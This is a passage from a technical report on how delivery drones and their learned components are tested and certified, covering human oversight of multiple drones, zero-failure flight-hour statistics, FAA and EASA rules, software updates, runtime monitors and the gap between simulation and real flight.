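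The FAA has moved quickly to approve such flights. An FAA notice (2024) describes plans by Wing, a delivery company, for up to 20 drones per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Wing allows up to 100, though not for paid deliveries beyond the pilot's sight. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) for Zipline, another delivery company, allows six. Both waivers require documented training and an audible or visual alert when, for example, a drone loses its control link or leaves its permitted area. Their provisions on training, alerts and multiple drones set no minimum share of faults that pilots must catch and no maximum time for them to take control.

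The waivers refer to the companies' applications, which may contain such evidence. Adams and colleagues wanted their data to inform the FAA and finished their report a year before Wing's waiver took effect, but this timing does not show that the FAA relied on the report.

### Checklists or experiments

The waivers resemble one of the two approaches that *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares for the oversight duties in the EU's AI Act. In the checklist approach, an auditor would confirm, for instance, that a stop button exists and that the pilots were warned about trusting AI too much. In the experimental approach, the people who will do the job monitor the system for a set time, and testers measure whether they detect its errors and override them correctly.

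Checklists take little effort to use, and different auditors should reach similar results. But an operator can satisfy every item even if its pilots miss most errors. It is also unclear how detailed a checklist should be. "The pilot has had training" could become a requirement for ten hours of training, or for ten hours that include night landings, with no clear point at which to stop adding detail.

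Experiments measure the result directly, but they need specialists in human behaviour and a lot of staff time, and the results may not carry over to another setting. A hit rate from daytime deliveries in a suburb might not apply to night deliveries in a city, and a software update could introduce errors that pilots have never seen. Langer and colleagues note that nobody has settled how often to repeat such tests. They also warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, since a company can justify its choice afterwards as the best one possible.

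One proposal is to follow a checklist with an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear result. But a checklist can give a clear result and still be wrong, as when every pilot has a training certificate and none can recognise a frozen camera image. It would be safer for auditors to use a checklist to inspect equipment, working hours and incentives, and an experiment to test whether pilots notice errors and respond correctly, because only observation can show this. To limit the cost, an operator could run a full experiment before approval and a shorter one after each major update, testing pilots on the kinds of error the new version makes.

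### Errors that almost never happen

Human oversight is harder to test when the software makes fewer errors. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a pilot checks 100 a day, the pilot will see an error about once every ten working days and take about 1,000 working days to see 100. Testers therefore stage many errors to save time. In the experiments by Faas and Hunt and their colleagues, something went wrong in every clip. Wing's pilots faced several unexpected events in an hour and knew roughly when the weather report would change.

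Frequent errors make people more alert. Sterz and colleagues note that when people see a system work reliably for a long time, they shift their attention elsewhere, which psychologists call "learned carelessness". A test with many errors is therefore likely to overestimate the share of errors people would catch in normal operation.

The hit rate would fall even if pilots never got bored. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for how strong the evidence of an error should be before a person acts on it. In simplified form:

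threshold = (correct outputs / wrong outputs) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

With a threshold of 10, the pilot should reject a site only if what is on the screen is at least ten times as likely when the output is wrong as when it is correct. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and the pilot has a constant d′ of 2.1 and always uses the best threshold.

| | Test: 1 output in 10 is wrong | Service: 1 output in 1,000 is wrong |
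|---|---|---|
| Best threshold | 0.09 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 99% | 49% |
| Correct outputs rejected | 53% | 2% |

The same attentive pilot catches 99% of errors in the test but only half in service. The drop isn't the pilot's fault, because when errors are rare, a suspicious shadow is much more likely to be just a shadow. Real pilots won't follow the formula exactly, but an operator that reported the 99% test result as evidence of safety would badly mislead the authority.

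One remedy is to make the test as uneventful as the job. With one staged error per eight-hour shift, collecting 100 responses takes 800 hours of pilots' time, compared with about 17 hours at six errors an hour. Long tests also occupy a simulator, and pilots who know they are in a test will probably still expect something to happen.

Another method is to insert staged errors into normal work without warning. Airport security does this by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. A drone operator could occasionally show a pilot a recorded image of an occupied site with the label "clear". The software would have to keep the real drone safe whatever the pilot did, and remove the staged image at once if a real emergency arose. Pilots who expect a staged error every day will look more carefully, which improves safety, but the measured hit rate then applies only for as long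 as the operator continues the practice.

Testers can also vary the error rate by giving separate groups of pilots one error in every 10, 100 or 500 outputs, then use the trend to estimate what would happen at one in 1,000. This requires less testing than using only the real rate, but the estimate extends beyond the data, and the group with the fewest errors, which matters most, provides the least information per hour.

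With any of these methods, the staged errors need to resemble the software's real ones. A pilot can easily see a person in a red coat in the middle of a lawn, but the detector would probably have found that person too. The pilot has to catch the cases the detector got wrong, such as someone in dark clothes on wet paving at dusk, and these may be hard for people as well. Testers can reuse actual misses from earlier tests, though a good detector will produce few of them.

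Operators can also use alerts to rely less on pilots' vigilance. An audible alert for bad weather would probably have helped Wing's pilots, because the system would have handed the problem to them instead of leaving them to detect it. Testers could then measure how often the alert sounds when it should and how often pilots respond correctly. Alerts work for problems that software can recognise, such as strong wind or a lost signal. They help little when a detector confidently labels an occupied site "clear", because no alarm sounds and the pilot still has to notice the person.

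## How many test flights are enough?

If a drone flies 3,000 hours without a failure, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 1,000 hours. A small fleet can fly that many hours in a few weeks. Large aeroplanes are allowed only about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and demonstrating that rate with one aircraft would take about 340,000 years of flying without failure. Drone regulators therefore accept flight hours as evidence mainly for lower-risk operations.

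### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the chance that a drone fails in any one hour, and assume it is the same in every hour and independent of what happened before. The chance of flying n hours without a failure is then

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. Testers look for the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

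If the true failure rate were above 3/n, more than 95% of tests of n flights would produce at least one failure. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours | One drone flying nonstop | 1,000 drones flying nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
| 1 in 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

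A test plan can allow for failures, but it then needs more flight hours. With one failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 4.7/n, and with two it is 6.3/n, so a plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 hours to support a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours. Testers have to choose the plan in advance. If they extend the test only after seeing a failure, an unsafe drone has more than a 5% chance of passing.

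A good drone can also fail a zero-failure test. A drone that averages one failure in 10,000 hours has a tenth of the failure rate allowed by a limit of one in 1,000, but it still has a 26% chance of failing a 3,000-hour test. To have a 95% chance of passing, it must average no more than one failure in about 58,000 hours.

Manufacturers will therefore want to restart the count after a failure. A drone that fails on average once every 1,000 hours has only a 5% chance of flying the next 3,000 hours without a failure, but if the count can restart any number of times, the drone will eventually succeed, after about 19,000 hours on average. An authority needs to see the failed attempts as well as the successful one, and to know what the manufacturer changed between them.

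The rule also depends on flying in representative conditions. Suppose a drone fails once per 100 hours in rain and never in dry weather. If a tenth of its real flying is in rain, its overall failure rate is one per 1,000 hours. A representative 3,000-hour test includes 300 hours of rain and has a 95% chance of exposing the problem. If the testers avoid bad weather and fly only 30 hours in rain, that chance drops to 26%.

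Repeating the same situation adds flight hours but little information. Suppose one garden in 100 contains something, such as a trampoline, that always makes the landing software fail. Testers who spend 3,000 hours delivering to the same 20 gardens have an 82% chance of never encountering such a garden. Their sample is 20 gardens, and success in all of them rules out only the possibility that the software fails in more than about 14% of gardens.

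### Flight hours in the European risk assessment

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a method for assessing drone flights in the specific category. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) includes its latest version, 2.5. SORA's targets are based on the safety level of crewed aviation: fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours, fewer than one mid-air collision per 10 million hours where pilots mainly keep clear of each other by sight, and fewer than one per billion hours where air traffic control keeps aircraft apart.

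An operator works out a ground risk class from the drone's size, its speed and the number of people below, and an air risk class from the airspace. Precautions can lower both. The two classes together determine the operation's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. The higher the level, the less often the operator may lose control of the drone. EASA's *Functional Test Based Means of Compliance with SC Light-UAS* (2022) sets the limit at 10 to the power of minus SAIL per flight hour, or one loss of control in 1,000 hours for SAIL III.

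A rate of one loss of control in 1,000 hours is compatible with a target of one death in a million hours if at most one loss of control in 1,000 kills someone on the ground. That proportion depends heavily on how many people are below the aircraft.

The functional test-based route lets a drone's designer replace part of the usual engineering evidence with failure-free flight hours. EASA accepts it up to SAIL III. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) uses the same hours but goes one level further, to SAIL IV, and its *GM1 Article 11 Annex E. Functional test based (FTB) methoology* rules the method out only above SAIL V. The table's hours for SAIL V and VI come from the rule of three, not from either authority.

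| SAIL | Limit on losses of control | Failure-free hours | Authority that gives this number of hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 in 10 hours | 30 | EASA and UK CAA |
| II | 1 in 100 hours | 300 | EASA and UK CAA |
| III | 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | EASA and UK CAA |
| IV | 1 in 10,000 hours | 30,000 | UK CAA |
| V | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | Neither |
| VI | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | Neither |

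For SAIL IV, EASA instead expects operators to use a drone whose design it has verified. For SAIL V and VI, it expects one with a type certificate, which is a formal approval of the design. A large delivery company could meet the British figure of 30,000 hours for SAIL IV in about six months by flying 20 drones eight hours a day, but it would have to keep the design stable throughout.

Operators can also qualify for a higher SAIL by building up flight hours in service. In EASA's example, a company starts with a SAIL II authorisation to fly over areas with up to 500 people per square kilometre. After 3,000 hours without losing control, it may be able to fly at SAIL III over areas with up to 5,000, with all other conditions unchanged. Ten times as many people are then at risk, but the flight record supports an upper limit on the drone's failure rate that is ten times lower, so the expected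 harm stays about the same. Denser districts often have taller buildings, though, which can block satellite signals. The operator has to show that the new area brings no new hazards, or that tests or analysis have dealt with them.

EASA attaches conditions that address some weaknesses of the statistics. The test flights have to cover everything the operator intends to do, including the limits of what the drone can handle, with the same procedures and crew training. Designers also have to set life limits for parts that wear out, based on the test drone with the most hours or cycles. Otherwise, 100 drones could fly 30 hours each and reach 3,000 hours without revealing a bearing that fails after 200 hours.

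The 2022 document describes 95% confidence as largely sufficient given the other uncertainties in the process. This is reasonable because, although 99% confidence would take only about 50% more hours, no number of extra hours would correct for testing in the wrong weather.

### The FAA's durability and reliability tests

In the United States, manufacturers of low-risk drones can obtain a type certificate through the FAA's durability and reliability testing. ASSURE's *Establish Risk-Based Thresholds for Approvals Needed to Certify UAS for Safe Operation* (2022), an FAA-sponsored university study, lists the conditions for "low risk". Among other things, the drone must stay within 400 feet of the ground, avoid open-air crowds and known icing, and have no more than 25,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy. One pilot may supervise at most 20 drones. Amazon's MK27-2 delivery drone, which weighs up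 to 89 pounds and cruises at up to 60 knots, has about 14,000 foot-pounds of kinetic energy at its maximum weight and cruising speed.

The FAA's *Special Class Airworthiness Criteria for the Amazon Logistics, Inc. MK27-2 Unmanned Aircraft* (2022) allow no failures in the required flights. When a commenter asked what percentage of failures would be acceptable, the FAA said none. A failure can be a loss of control, a departure from the permitted area, an emergency landing outside the recovery zone, or a "loss of flight", which covers collisions and other cases in which the drone can't complete its flight as planned. An unplanned parachute landing outside the recovery zone therefore counts as a failure even if it hurts nobody. The tests must also use pilots of ordinary skill and the highest planned number of drones per pilot.

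The number of flight hours required depends on the operation, and the FAA settles the means of compliance for each project. The FAA requires fewer hours for farm work in the countryside than for the same aircraft delivering parcels in a city. It first planned to tie the hours to population density, but concluded that density can be a misleading measure. A route through a city may follow a park, while an industrial area with few residents can be crowded during working hours. According to ASSURE, the change to "reliability categories" made it harder for applicants to plan their tests and budgets.

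The FAA does not present the flight hours as proof of a particular failure rate. When a commenter asked whether the tests were meant to show compliance with a quantitative safety objective, the FAA replied that manufacturers should demonstrate durability and reliability by accumulating successful hours. The rule of three still gives the lowest failure rate that such a record can support, which is about one failure in 170 hours after 500 hours without a failure, or about one in 1,700 after 5,000.

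Researchers in the ASSURE study followed several manufacturers for 23 months. The initial estimate for the whole process was 90 days, but to the researchers' knowledge, only a few companies had reached the flight-test stage after two and a half years. Changing requirements and slow document reviews caused many of the delays, so the study provides little evidence about how hard the flying itself is.

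Matternet's M2 became the first non-military drone to receive an FAA type certificate, after a four-year evaluation, according to AVweb's *First Drone Earns FAA Type Certificate*. *How Matternet's drone delivery system achieved an industry first regulatory certification*, by the company's law firm, Hogan Lovells, describes tests over thousands of flights. The total hours flown depend on the length of each flight. If each lasted 15 minutes, 4,000 flights would total 1,000 hours, enough to support a limit of about one failure in 330 hours.

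US rules on routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight may soon change. The FAA has until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule, Part 108, but Ryan reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (2026) that the text was still under federal review on 3 December.

### What flight hours miss in a learned component

The FAA and European authorities disagree on what flight hours can show about software. EASA suggested that the FAA also require a structured development process for the MK27-2's critical software. The FAA declined because it wanted to evaluate the aircraft as a whole, and argued that successful tests give confidence in the components. The UK CAA warns that operating hours do not allow accurate analysis of some software-based systems, which need other methods such as model checking, a form of mathematical verification.

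The British warning applies especially to functions that rarely act. Suppose a drone needs its emergency-landing software once in 1,000 hours. In a 3,000-hour test, the software will run about three times. Three successes out of three rule out only failure rates above 63% per landing, even though the drone has a clean record of 3,000 hours. To support a claim that the software wrongly clears at most one occupied landing site in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials at occupied sites without a miss, so they have to stage those trials.

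The UK CAA calls for "induced failure tests", in which testers deliberately trigger the conditions that activate a backup system. The FAA requires manufacturers to show that the drone stays under control and within its operating area after failures such as a lost motor, radio link or satellite signal. A few of these tests can show that a backup works, but not how often it works.

A flight hour counted as a success can also contain serious errors. If the landing software declares an occupied site clear and the person there steps out of the way, the drone still completes its flight under control, and the hour counts as a success. Testers who record every wrong decision learn more from the same flights. If 100 wrong clearances occur for every injury, estimating the rate of wrong clearances takes about a hundredth of the flying needed to estimate the injury rate. To convert the first rate into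 the second, testers still need to know the ratio of wrong clearances to injuries, which may differ between a quiet garden and a school playground.

### What a software update does to the evidence

The rule of three applies only to the version of the drone that flew the tests. In conventional software, engineers can trace which functions a changed line of code affects and repeat the relevant tests. Retraining can alter every number in a neural network, so engineers may not be able to limit the retesting in this way. A detector retrained to find people in dark coats might start to miss people in white coats on pale concrete.

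EASA's 2022 method requires designers to freeze the drone's configuration before test flights begin. A later change to the aircraft, the control unit or the radio link may invalidate the hours already flown. If a failure occurs, the designer has to find its cause and agree any modification with EASA. If the modification could affect the earlier results, the designer has to run additional tests to show that those hours are still valid before resuming the programme. In extreme cases, the designer effectively has to start the programme again.

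Frequent software updates limit the reliability that a company can demonstrate through flight hours. Bolck and colleagues point out that AI advances within months, while certification usually takes years. If a company flies 20 drones for eight hours a day each and updates the software every 30 days, each version flies 4,800 hours. Even without a failure, those hours can support a limit of only one failure in 1,600 hours. If every update voided the earlier hours, ten years of flying without a failure would not improve that limit.

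EASA's additional tests are one way to reuse earlier evidence after a design change. The number needed depends on the change and on how well the designer understands the original failure. EASA also allows ground or laboratory tests to replace some flight hours if they give at least the same confidence. But it warns that changing a design after approval may take more work if the approval relied on flight hours. EASA raised the same concern about the MK27-2, and the FAA replied that the usual rules for changes to certified aircraft would apply and that it was developing procedures for drones.

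Recorded flights can help show what an update changed. Testers run the new detector on the stored images and examine every case in which it disagrees with the old one. If the two differ on 40 of 12,000 landing sites, testers can check all 40. The comparison is much weaker if developers used the same recordings for retraining, because the new version may do well on those images and still fail on others. Replay is also limited for software that steers, because once the new version gives a different command, the drone would have flown elsewhere and recorded different images.

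A drone can also carry the new version in "shadow mode", where it receives live data and computes outputs but doesn't control the flight. This produces fresh data without exposing anyone to the new version's mistakes, though it can't show where the new version would have taken the drone.

Testers can also give partial credit to hours flown on the previous version. If they count 3,000 of those clean hours at half their value, they need 1,500 new clean hours to support a limit of one failure per 1,000 hours. The choice of one half is a judgement about how similar the versions are, and clean flight records can't confirm it.

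### Runtime monitors and simple backups

Aircraft engineers demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours by combining parts that fail independently, rather than by flying billions of hours. Two independent channels that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. This doesn't work with two copies of the same neural network, because both will make the same mistake on the same image. Importance sampling can estimate very low failure rates from fewer simulated flights, but the estimate depends on the simulator and the assumed probabilities.

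The main engineering alternative is to limit what the learned component can do. ASTM F3269, an industry standard, describes this approach, known as run-time assurance. It works in four steps:

1. The learned component proposes a command.
2. A runtime monitor checks the drone's state against fixed safety limits.
3. If the drone is safely within the limits, the command goes through.
4. If it is about to cross one, a switch gives control to a simple backup, which might make the drone stop and hover.

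Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup by conventional methods. They can then accept weaker evidence about the learned component, and updating that component need not invalidate the evidence for the other parts.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to succeed. Suppose a drone flies towards a forbidden area at 15 metres per second, switching to the backup takes half a second, and the backup brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The drone covers 7.5 metres before braking and 22.5 metres while braking, so the monitor must act at least 30 metres from the boundary. It will therefore also interrupt flights in which the learned component would have turned away at 20 metres. A larger margin for wind and position errors makes the drone safer but causes more of these false alarms.

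Position, height and speed are easy to check with a few lines of code. Checking whether someone is standing on a landing site is much harder, because telling a person from a bush generally takes another learned component. A simple heat sensor could rule out any site with a warm patch, but on a summer afternoon it might rule out most paved surfaces.

If the learned component fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours and the monitor misses 1% of those failures, the combined rate is

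1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 million hours

The multiplication is valid only if the monitor's misses are independent of the conditions that cause the failures. If a tenth of the failures happen in fog that also keeps the monitor from detecting them, and the monitor misses 1% of the rest, it misses 10.9% of all failures. The combined rate is then one in about 92,000 hours, nearly 11 times the original one in a million. If the backup fails in 1% of the cases in which it takes over, the original rate doubles to about one in 500,000 hours, even with independent misses.

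If the learned component and the monitor fail independently, far less testing is needed. To support a rate of one failure in a million hours directly, testers need three million failure-free hours. They could instead support two separate figures: one failure in 10,000 hours for the learned component and one missed failure in 100 for the monitor. That takes 30,000 failure-free hours with the learned component and 299 staged failures, all of which the monitor catches. (With 95% confidence in each figure, confidence in their product is at least 90%.) But if testers stage all 299 failures in clear air, they won't find out whether fog defeats both parts.

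Miss rates in the available tests are far above 1%. Superialist, the erratic-steering monitor that Khatiri and colleagues built, caught 87% of unsafe flights in one set of simulations and 52% in the other. If a monitor caught the same shares of a learned component's failures and the backup always worked, a rate of one failure in 10,000 hours would fall to one uncaught failure in about 77,000 or 21,000 hours. These results are weak evidence about simple monitors for height or position, and are more relevant to dangers that a fixed limit can't capture.

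False alarms also disrupt service. A company that makes 1,000 half-hour deliveries a day with a component that fails once in 10,000 hours would have one dangerous failure every 20 days. A monitor that catches 87% of these failures would prevent one every 23 days, but at Superialist's false-alarm rate of 10% it would also interrupt about 2,300 safe flights in that time. The false-alarm rate would probably be lower in ordinary service.

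Whether 2,300 interruptions are acceptable depends on the backup. If each alarm leads to an emergency landing, the monitor reduces total harm only if the average landing does less than 1/2,300 as much harm as a dangerous failure. If the drone merely slows down for 20 seconds while it checks its surroundings, the false alarms take up about 13 hours of flying time for each failure prevented. Slowing down is much less disruptive than landing, but testers would have to show that it is enough to prevent the accident.

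## Do results from simulators and test ranges hold in real flight?

Superialist's false-alarm rate comes from simulated flights, as do most of the results on edge cases. The simulation gap is the difference between how a drone behaves in a simulator and in real flight. The available comparisons are small, but they suggest that faults in decision logic found in simulation often reappear in real flight. They provide little evidence about cameras in bad weather or software for recognising people. Test ranges also differ from real operations, partly because permission to fly is hardest to get for the most dangerous conditions.

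### What each stage of testing leaves out

Developers usually move from cheap, controlled tests to expensive, realistic ones. The Technology Innovation Institute's *A Testing Framework for E2E Zero Trust* describes how a research centre in Abu Dhabi does this. The centre first tests each component separately, then simulates the complete system on ordinary computers. Next it connects the drone's real electronics to the simulator, a method called hardware in the loop. It then flies the drone in an indoor laboratory, in a netted outdoor cage, and finally in open air.

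| Stage | What testers control | What is missing or simplified | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software simulation | Weather, obstacles, faults and timing | Real airflow, motors, sensors and radio delays | Seconds or minutes of computer time |
| Hardware in the loop | The simulated surroundings | Real gusts, movement through air, and anything the simulator omits | The full length of the flight, on one set of electronics |
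| Indoor hall | Light, obstacles and artificial wind | Satellite signals, rain, birds and long distances | A crew, a charged battery and sometimes a broken drone |
| Outdoor range | Route, obstacles and staged faults | Crowds, city radio interference and years of sensor wear | A crew, permission to fly and a wait for the right weather |
| Operation | Route and weather limits | Nothing, though rare conditions may take years to occur | Little extra money, but the public shares the risk |

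Small simplifications in a simulator can matter in real flight. In the institute's software simulation, messages between components arrive instantly. If the real radio link takes 0.2 seconds to deliver a "stop" command, a drone flying at 10 metres per second travels another 2 metres before it starts to brake. Hardware-in-the-loop testing reveals such delays, along with overheating and excessive power use.

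The indoor laboratory has a different weakness, which is that its position data is too accurate. Satellite positioning is unreliable indoors, so motion-capture cameras track the drone and send it their measurements in place of satellite coordinates. These cameras are typically accurate to within millimetres, whereas ordinary satellite positioning can be wrong by metres. A drone that passes half a metre from a wall indoors might hit the same wall outdoors. The netted cage exposes the drone to real satellite signals, wind, heat and sunlight, and contains it if it loses control.

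A safety pilot stands ready to take over in all the institute's real flights. This protects people and equipment, but the pilot interrupts some failures before testers can see how they would have ended. Testers should therefore count every takeover as a possible failure and replay the flight in a simulator to estimate what would have happened without the pilot.

*Computing on the Fly* (Butler, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 47 experts from universities, industry and government, warns that AI models trained only in simulation often fail on physical drones. Simulators omit or simplify turbulence, motor delays, sensor noise, lighting and satellite signals that bounce off buildings. The report recommends adding detail to simulators and studying which differences from real flight affect safety and which affect only performance. For example, an error in simulated battery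 drain may only shorten a delivery route, but an error in simulated glare may keep a drone from detecting a person.

### Four of six simulated faults reappeared in flight

Researchers at the University of Notre Dame and the University of Innsbruck took faults found in a simulator and tried to reproduce them outdoors. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) presents their tool, SaFUZZ, which tests what happens when a drone changes flight mode at an awkward moment. In one mode, for example, the drone follows its mission, and in another the pilot steers while the autopilot holds the position steady.

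The researchers used SaFUZZ to test Drone Response, search-and-rescue software that their own group develops. In each test, SaFUZZ waits until the simulated drone reaches a chosen state, such as take-off, then sends a command to change mode after a random delay, sometimes with added wind, GPS noise or compass interference. A decision tree then classifies the result as a pass, a failure or an invalid test. The researchers ran 11,160 tests in 248 hours on one computer, an average of 80 seconds each.

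Seventy-seven runs ended in failure. The researchers grouped these into 11 cases and reviewed them with the software's lead architect. Eight were real faults, and the other three came from mistakes in the decision tree. The researchers then tested six of the eight faults in flight on a six-rotor drone.

| Fault in the simulator | Result in real flight |
|---|---|
| Drone ignores a command to land while hovering | Reproduced: it started to land, then flew on to the next waypoint |
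| Drone ignores the pilot's attempt to take control during take-off | Reproduced |
| Drone switches rapidly between landing and its mission | Reproduced: it nearly crashed, and the pilot had to save it |
| Drone ignores a command to return during take-off | Reproduced |
| Drone ignores the pilot while returning after it crosses a geofence | Not reproduced |
| Drone ignores the pilot after a geofence warning | Not reproduced: it obeyed at once |
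| GPS noise makes the drone switch between landing and take-off | Not flown, because the team could not easily control satellite conditions |
| Motors stay on after landing in a manual mode | Not flown, because the landing could cause a crash |

Both faults that failed to reappear in the field involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that triggers a warning or an automatic return when the drone crosses it. Chambers and colleagues conclude that the simulator represented the geofence poorly. In the field, the real geofence behaved inconsistently and often triggered early, which the team had not expected.

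Chance may also have played a part. The paper gives one outcome for each field test, and some of the simulated faults were intermittent. For example, when the pilot tried to take control one to five seconds into take-off, the simulated drone ignored the command in 65% of runs. Even if the simulator matched the real drone exactly, a single real flight with the same timing would have a 35% chance of not showing the fault. Testers would need at least three flights to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

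Six faults are also too few to give a reliable reproduction rate. Even if they were a random sample of all faults SaFUZZ could find, the 95% confidence interval for the share that reappears in flight would be about 22% to 96%. The sample was not random, because the researchers left out the fault that was too dangerous to fly and the one that depended on satellite conditions.

Real faults that never appear in the simulator are the more worrying errors for safety. The field tests covered only scenarios that had already failed in simulation, so they were not designed to find such faults. To find them, testers would also have to fly a random sample of the scenarios that the simulated drone had passed. If 59 of these flights in a row succeeded, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of the simulator's passes would fail in reality.

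Real flights can also miss faults. Over 18 months, the Drone Response developers ran thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights, but found only one of the faults that SaFUZZ identified. Pilots rarely have a reason to take control in the first second of take-off, so hundreds of ordinary flights may never include a takeover at that point. SaFUZZ found the take-off fault by systematically varying when the pilot took control. Once the team knew the exact conditions, a single outdoor flight confirmed it.

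These faults were in conventional software that switches between modes, and the simulator could send it much the same commands as a real pilot's controller. Testing a neural network that looks for people also requires realistic images, so the four reproduced faults are weak evidence that a landing-site detector would make the same mistakes in simulation and in real flight.

### Similar averages do not establish equivalence

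*FlightDiffusion* (Serpiva, Lykov and colleagues, 2025) compared success rates instead of individual faults. Its system takes one camera image and a written instruction, such as "fly through the gate", and generates a short video of the flight as the drone's camera would record it. Other software calculates the camera's path through the video, and the drone follows that path.

The researchers flew nine manoeuvres, including a tunnel and a landing, 20 times each in simulation and 20 times in reality. They succeeded in 113 of 180 simulated attempts (0.628) and 111 of 180 real ones (0.617). The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.758), and the researchers described performance in the two settings as "statistically equivalent".

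That conclusion does not follow. A test for a difference assumes there is none and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With little data, almost no result is surprising enough. If the researchers had flown each manoeuvre only twice, they would have been even less likely to find a significant difference, but the evidence that simulation matches reality would have been weaker.

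A confidence interval shows how large a difference the data allow. The published test compares the nine pairs of success rates and gives t = 0.318, which is the average difference divided by its standard error. The interval follows from these figures:

standard error = 0.011 / 0.318 ≈ 0.035

95% interval = 0.011 ± 2.306 × 0.035 ≈ −0.07 to 0.09

The standard multiplier for nine pairs is 2.306. The true success rate in reality could therefore be anywhere from 9 percentage points lower than in simulation to 7 points higher. The uncertainty is much greater for a single manoeuvre. If a drone succeeded in 12 of 20 attempts in each setting, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −30 to 30 points.

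An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It works in four steps:

1. Before the flights, testers choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter in use.
2. They assume that the true difference is at least that large.
3. They fly the tests and calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference. (This corresponds to two tests, one in each direction, that each have a 5% chance of error.)
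4. They conclude that the settings are equivalent only if the whole interval lies within the margin.

For FlightDiffusion, the 90% interval runs from about −5 to 8 points, so the data would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points but fail one with a margin of 5. Serpiva and colleagues set no margin, and choosing one after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the test. A team would need roughly 1,600 flights in each setting to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points, assuming the flights are independent and both true success rates are 62%.

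Even a margin of 5 percentage points is far too wide for a dangerous error. A detector that missed 0.1% of occupied landing sites in simulation and 4% in real flight would be within the margin, although the real rate was 40 times as high. For rare errors, testers should set the margin as a ratio, for example by requiring the real miss rate to be at most twice the simulated one.

The task also has to be the same in both settings. The simulated flights took place in a small virtual city and the real ones in an indoor arena with gates, mats and a tunnel. If the arena was easier than the city, it could have hidden a drop in performance on real hardware. The arena also had no weather, so the comparison does not show how the system would perform in wind or rain. The drone failed more than a third of the time in both settings, so testers would need to compare the causes of failure as well as the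 totals. Success rates could match even if the drone hit gates in simulation but lost track of its position in reality, which are different problems.

### Test ranges and permission to fly

Outdoor ranges let developers expose a drone to real weather without putting the public at risk. Bolck and colleagues describe LINA, a test facility near Zurich, and compare it with several other European sites. LINA has an indoor hall with motion capture in Winterthur and an outdoor range at the nearby Hegmatten Airfield. A partner site in Dübendorf lets drones fly between indoor and outdoor spaces and through extreme heat, water and obstacles such as trees.

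| Site | What it offers, according to Bolck and colleagues | Drawbacks they name |
|---|---|---|
| LINA, near Zurich | Indoor and outdoor tests close to a city, including flights beyond the pilot's sight | None |
| Val Cristallina, Swiss Alps | High-risk tests with little other traffic, including flights beyond the pilot's sight | Remote, often closed by weather or military shooting, and without urban surroundings |
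| Cochstedt, Germany | Tests of large drones, including cargo drones | Remote, and outside users must obtain their own approvals |

The comparison needs some caution because people who built LINA helped write it, as did employees of two LINA partners, the delivery company Matternet and the air traffic control provider Skyguide. They recommend expanding facilities like LINA and announce a successor project. To choose between the sites, a developer would need figures for the cost of a test day, the wait for approval and the number of days lost to weather, but the comparison gives none of these. Hegmatten may be closer to a city than Val Cristallina, but flights that stay over an airfield don't test how a drone flies between apartment blocks.

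Val Cristallina suits risky tests because hardly anyone lives there, but for the same reason tests there can't show how a drone behaves in a city. To get permission to fly over a city, an operator must first produce a risk assessment showing that the flight would be safe enough, yet the most direct evidence for that assessment would come from flying over a city. Bolck and colleagues note that uncertainty about acceptable risk holds back missions such as autonomous flights over populated areas, despite their high commercial value.

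Permission can also be an issue at a dedicated range. Amazon tests its delivery drones at a range in Pendleton, Oregon, which had an environmental assessment in 2022. The FAA's *Amazon Prime Air Amendment to Operations Specifications (OpSpecs)* (2025) re-evaluates that assessment for a change to the company's operating terms.

Testers can also get part of the evidence by recording city images from a crewed helicopter and running the detector on them afterwards. The footage shows real streets, but the detector's errors don't affect the flight. Or they can build a mock street on a range, where errors do affect the flight but the people are actors or dummies who behave as the testers planned.

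Ranges are most useful for staging hazards that testers would not create in a customer's garden. In February 2025, Amazon tested how its MK30 delivery drone responds when something blocks its way after a delivery. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) says that staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The test ended in a collision that caused substantial damage but no injuries. Butler and colleagues argue that testers cannot safely induce real failures such as damaged sensors or extreme weather. The Pendleton tests suggest that testers can safely stage at least blocked landing areas and lost engines, though accidents during such tests show why the site must be empty.

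Results from different ranges are hard to compare because test areas have no harmonised standard. Suppose two ranges both report that a drone completed 99% of its flights. The first stops testing when the wind exceeds 8 metres per second and leaves out flights that the safety pilot interrupted. The second tests in winds of up to 12 metres per second and counts interrupted flights as failures. The same 99% then represents very different levels of robustness.

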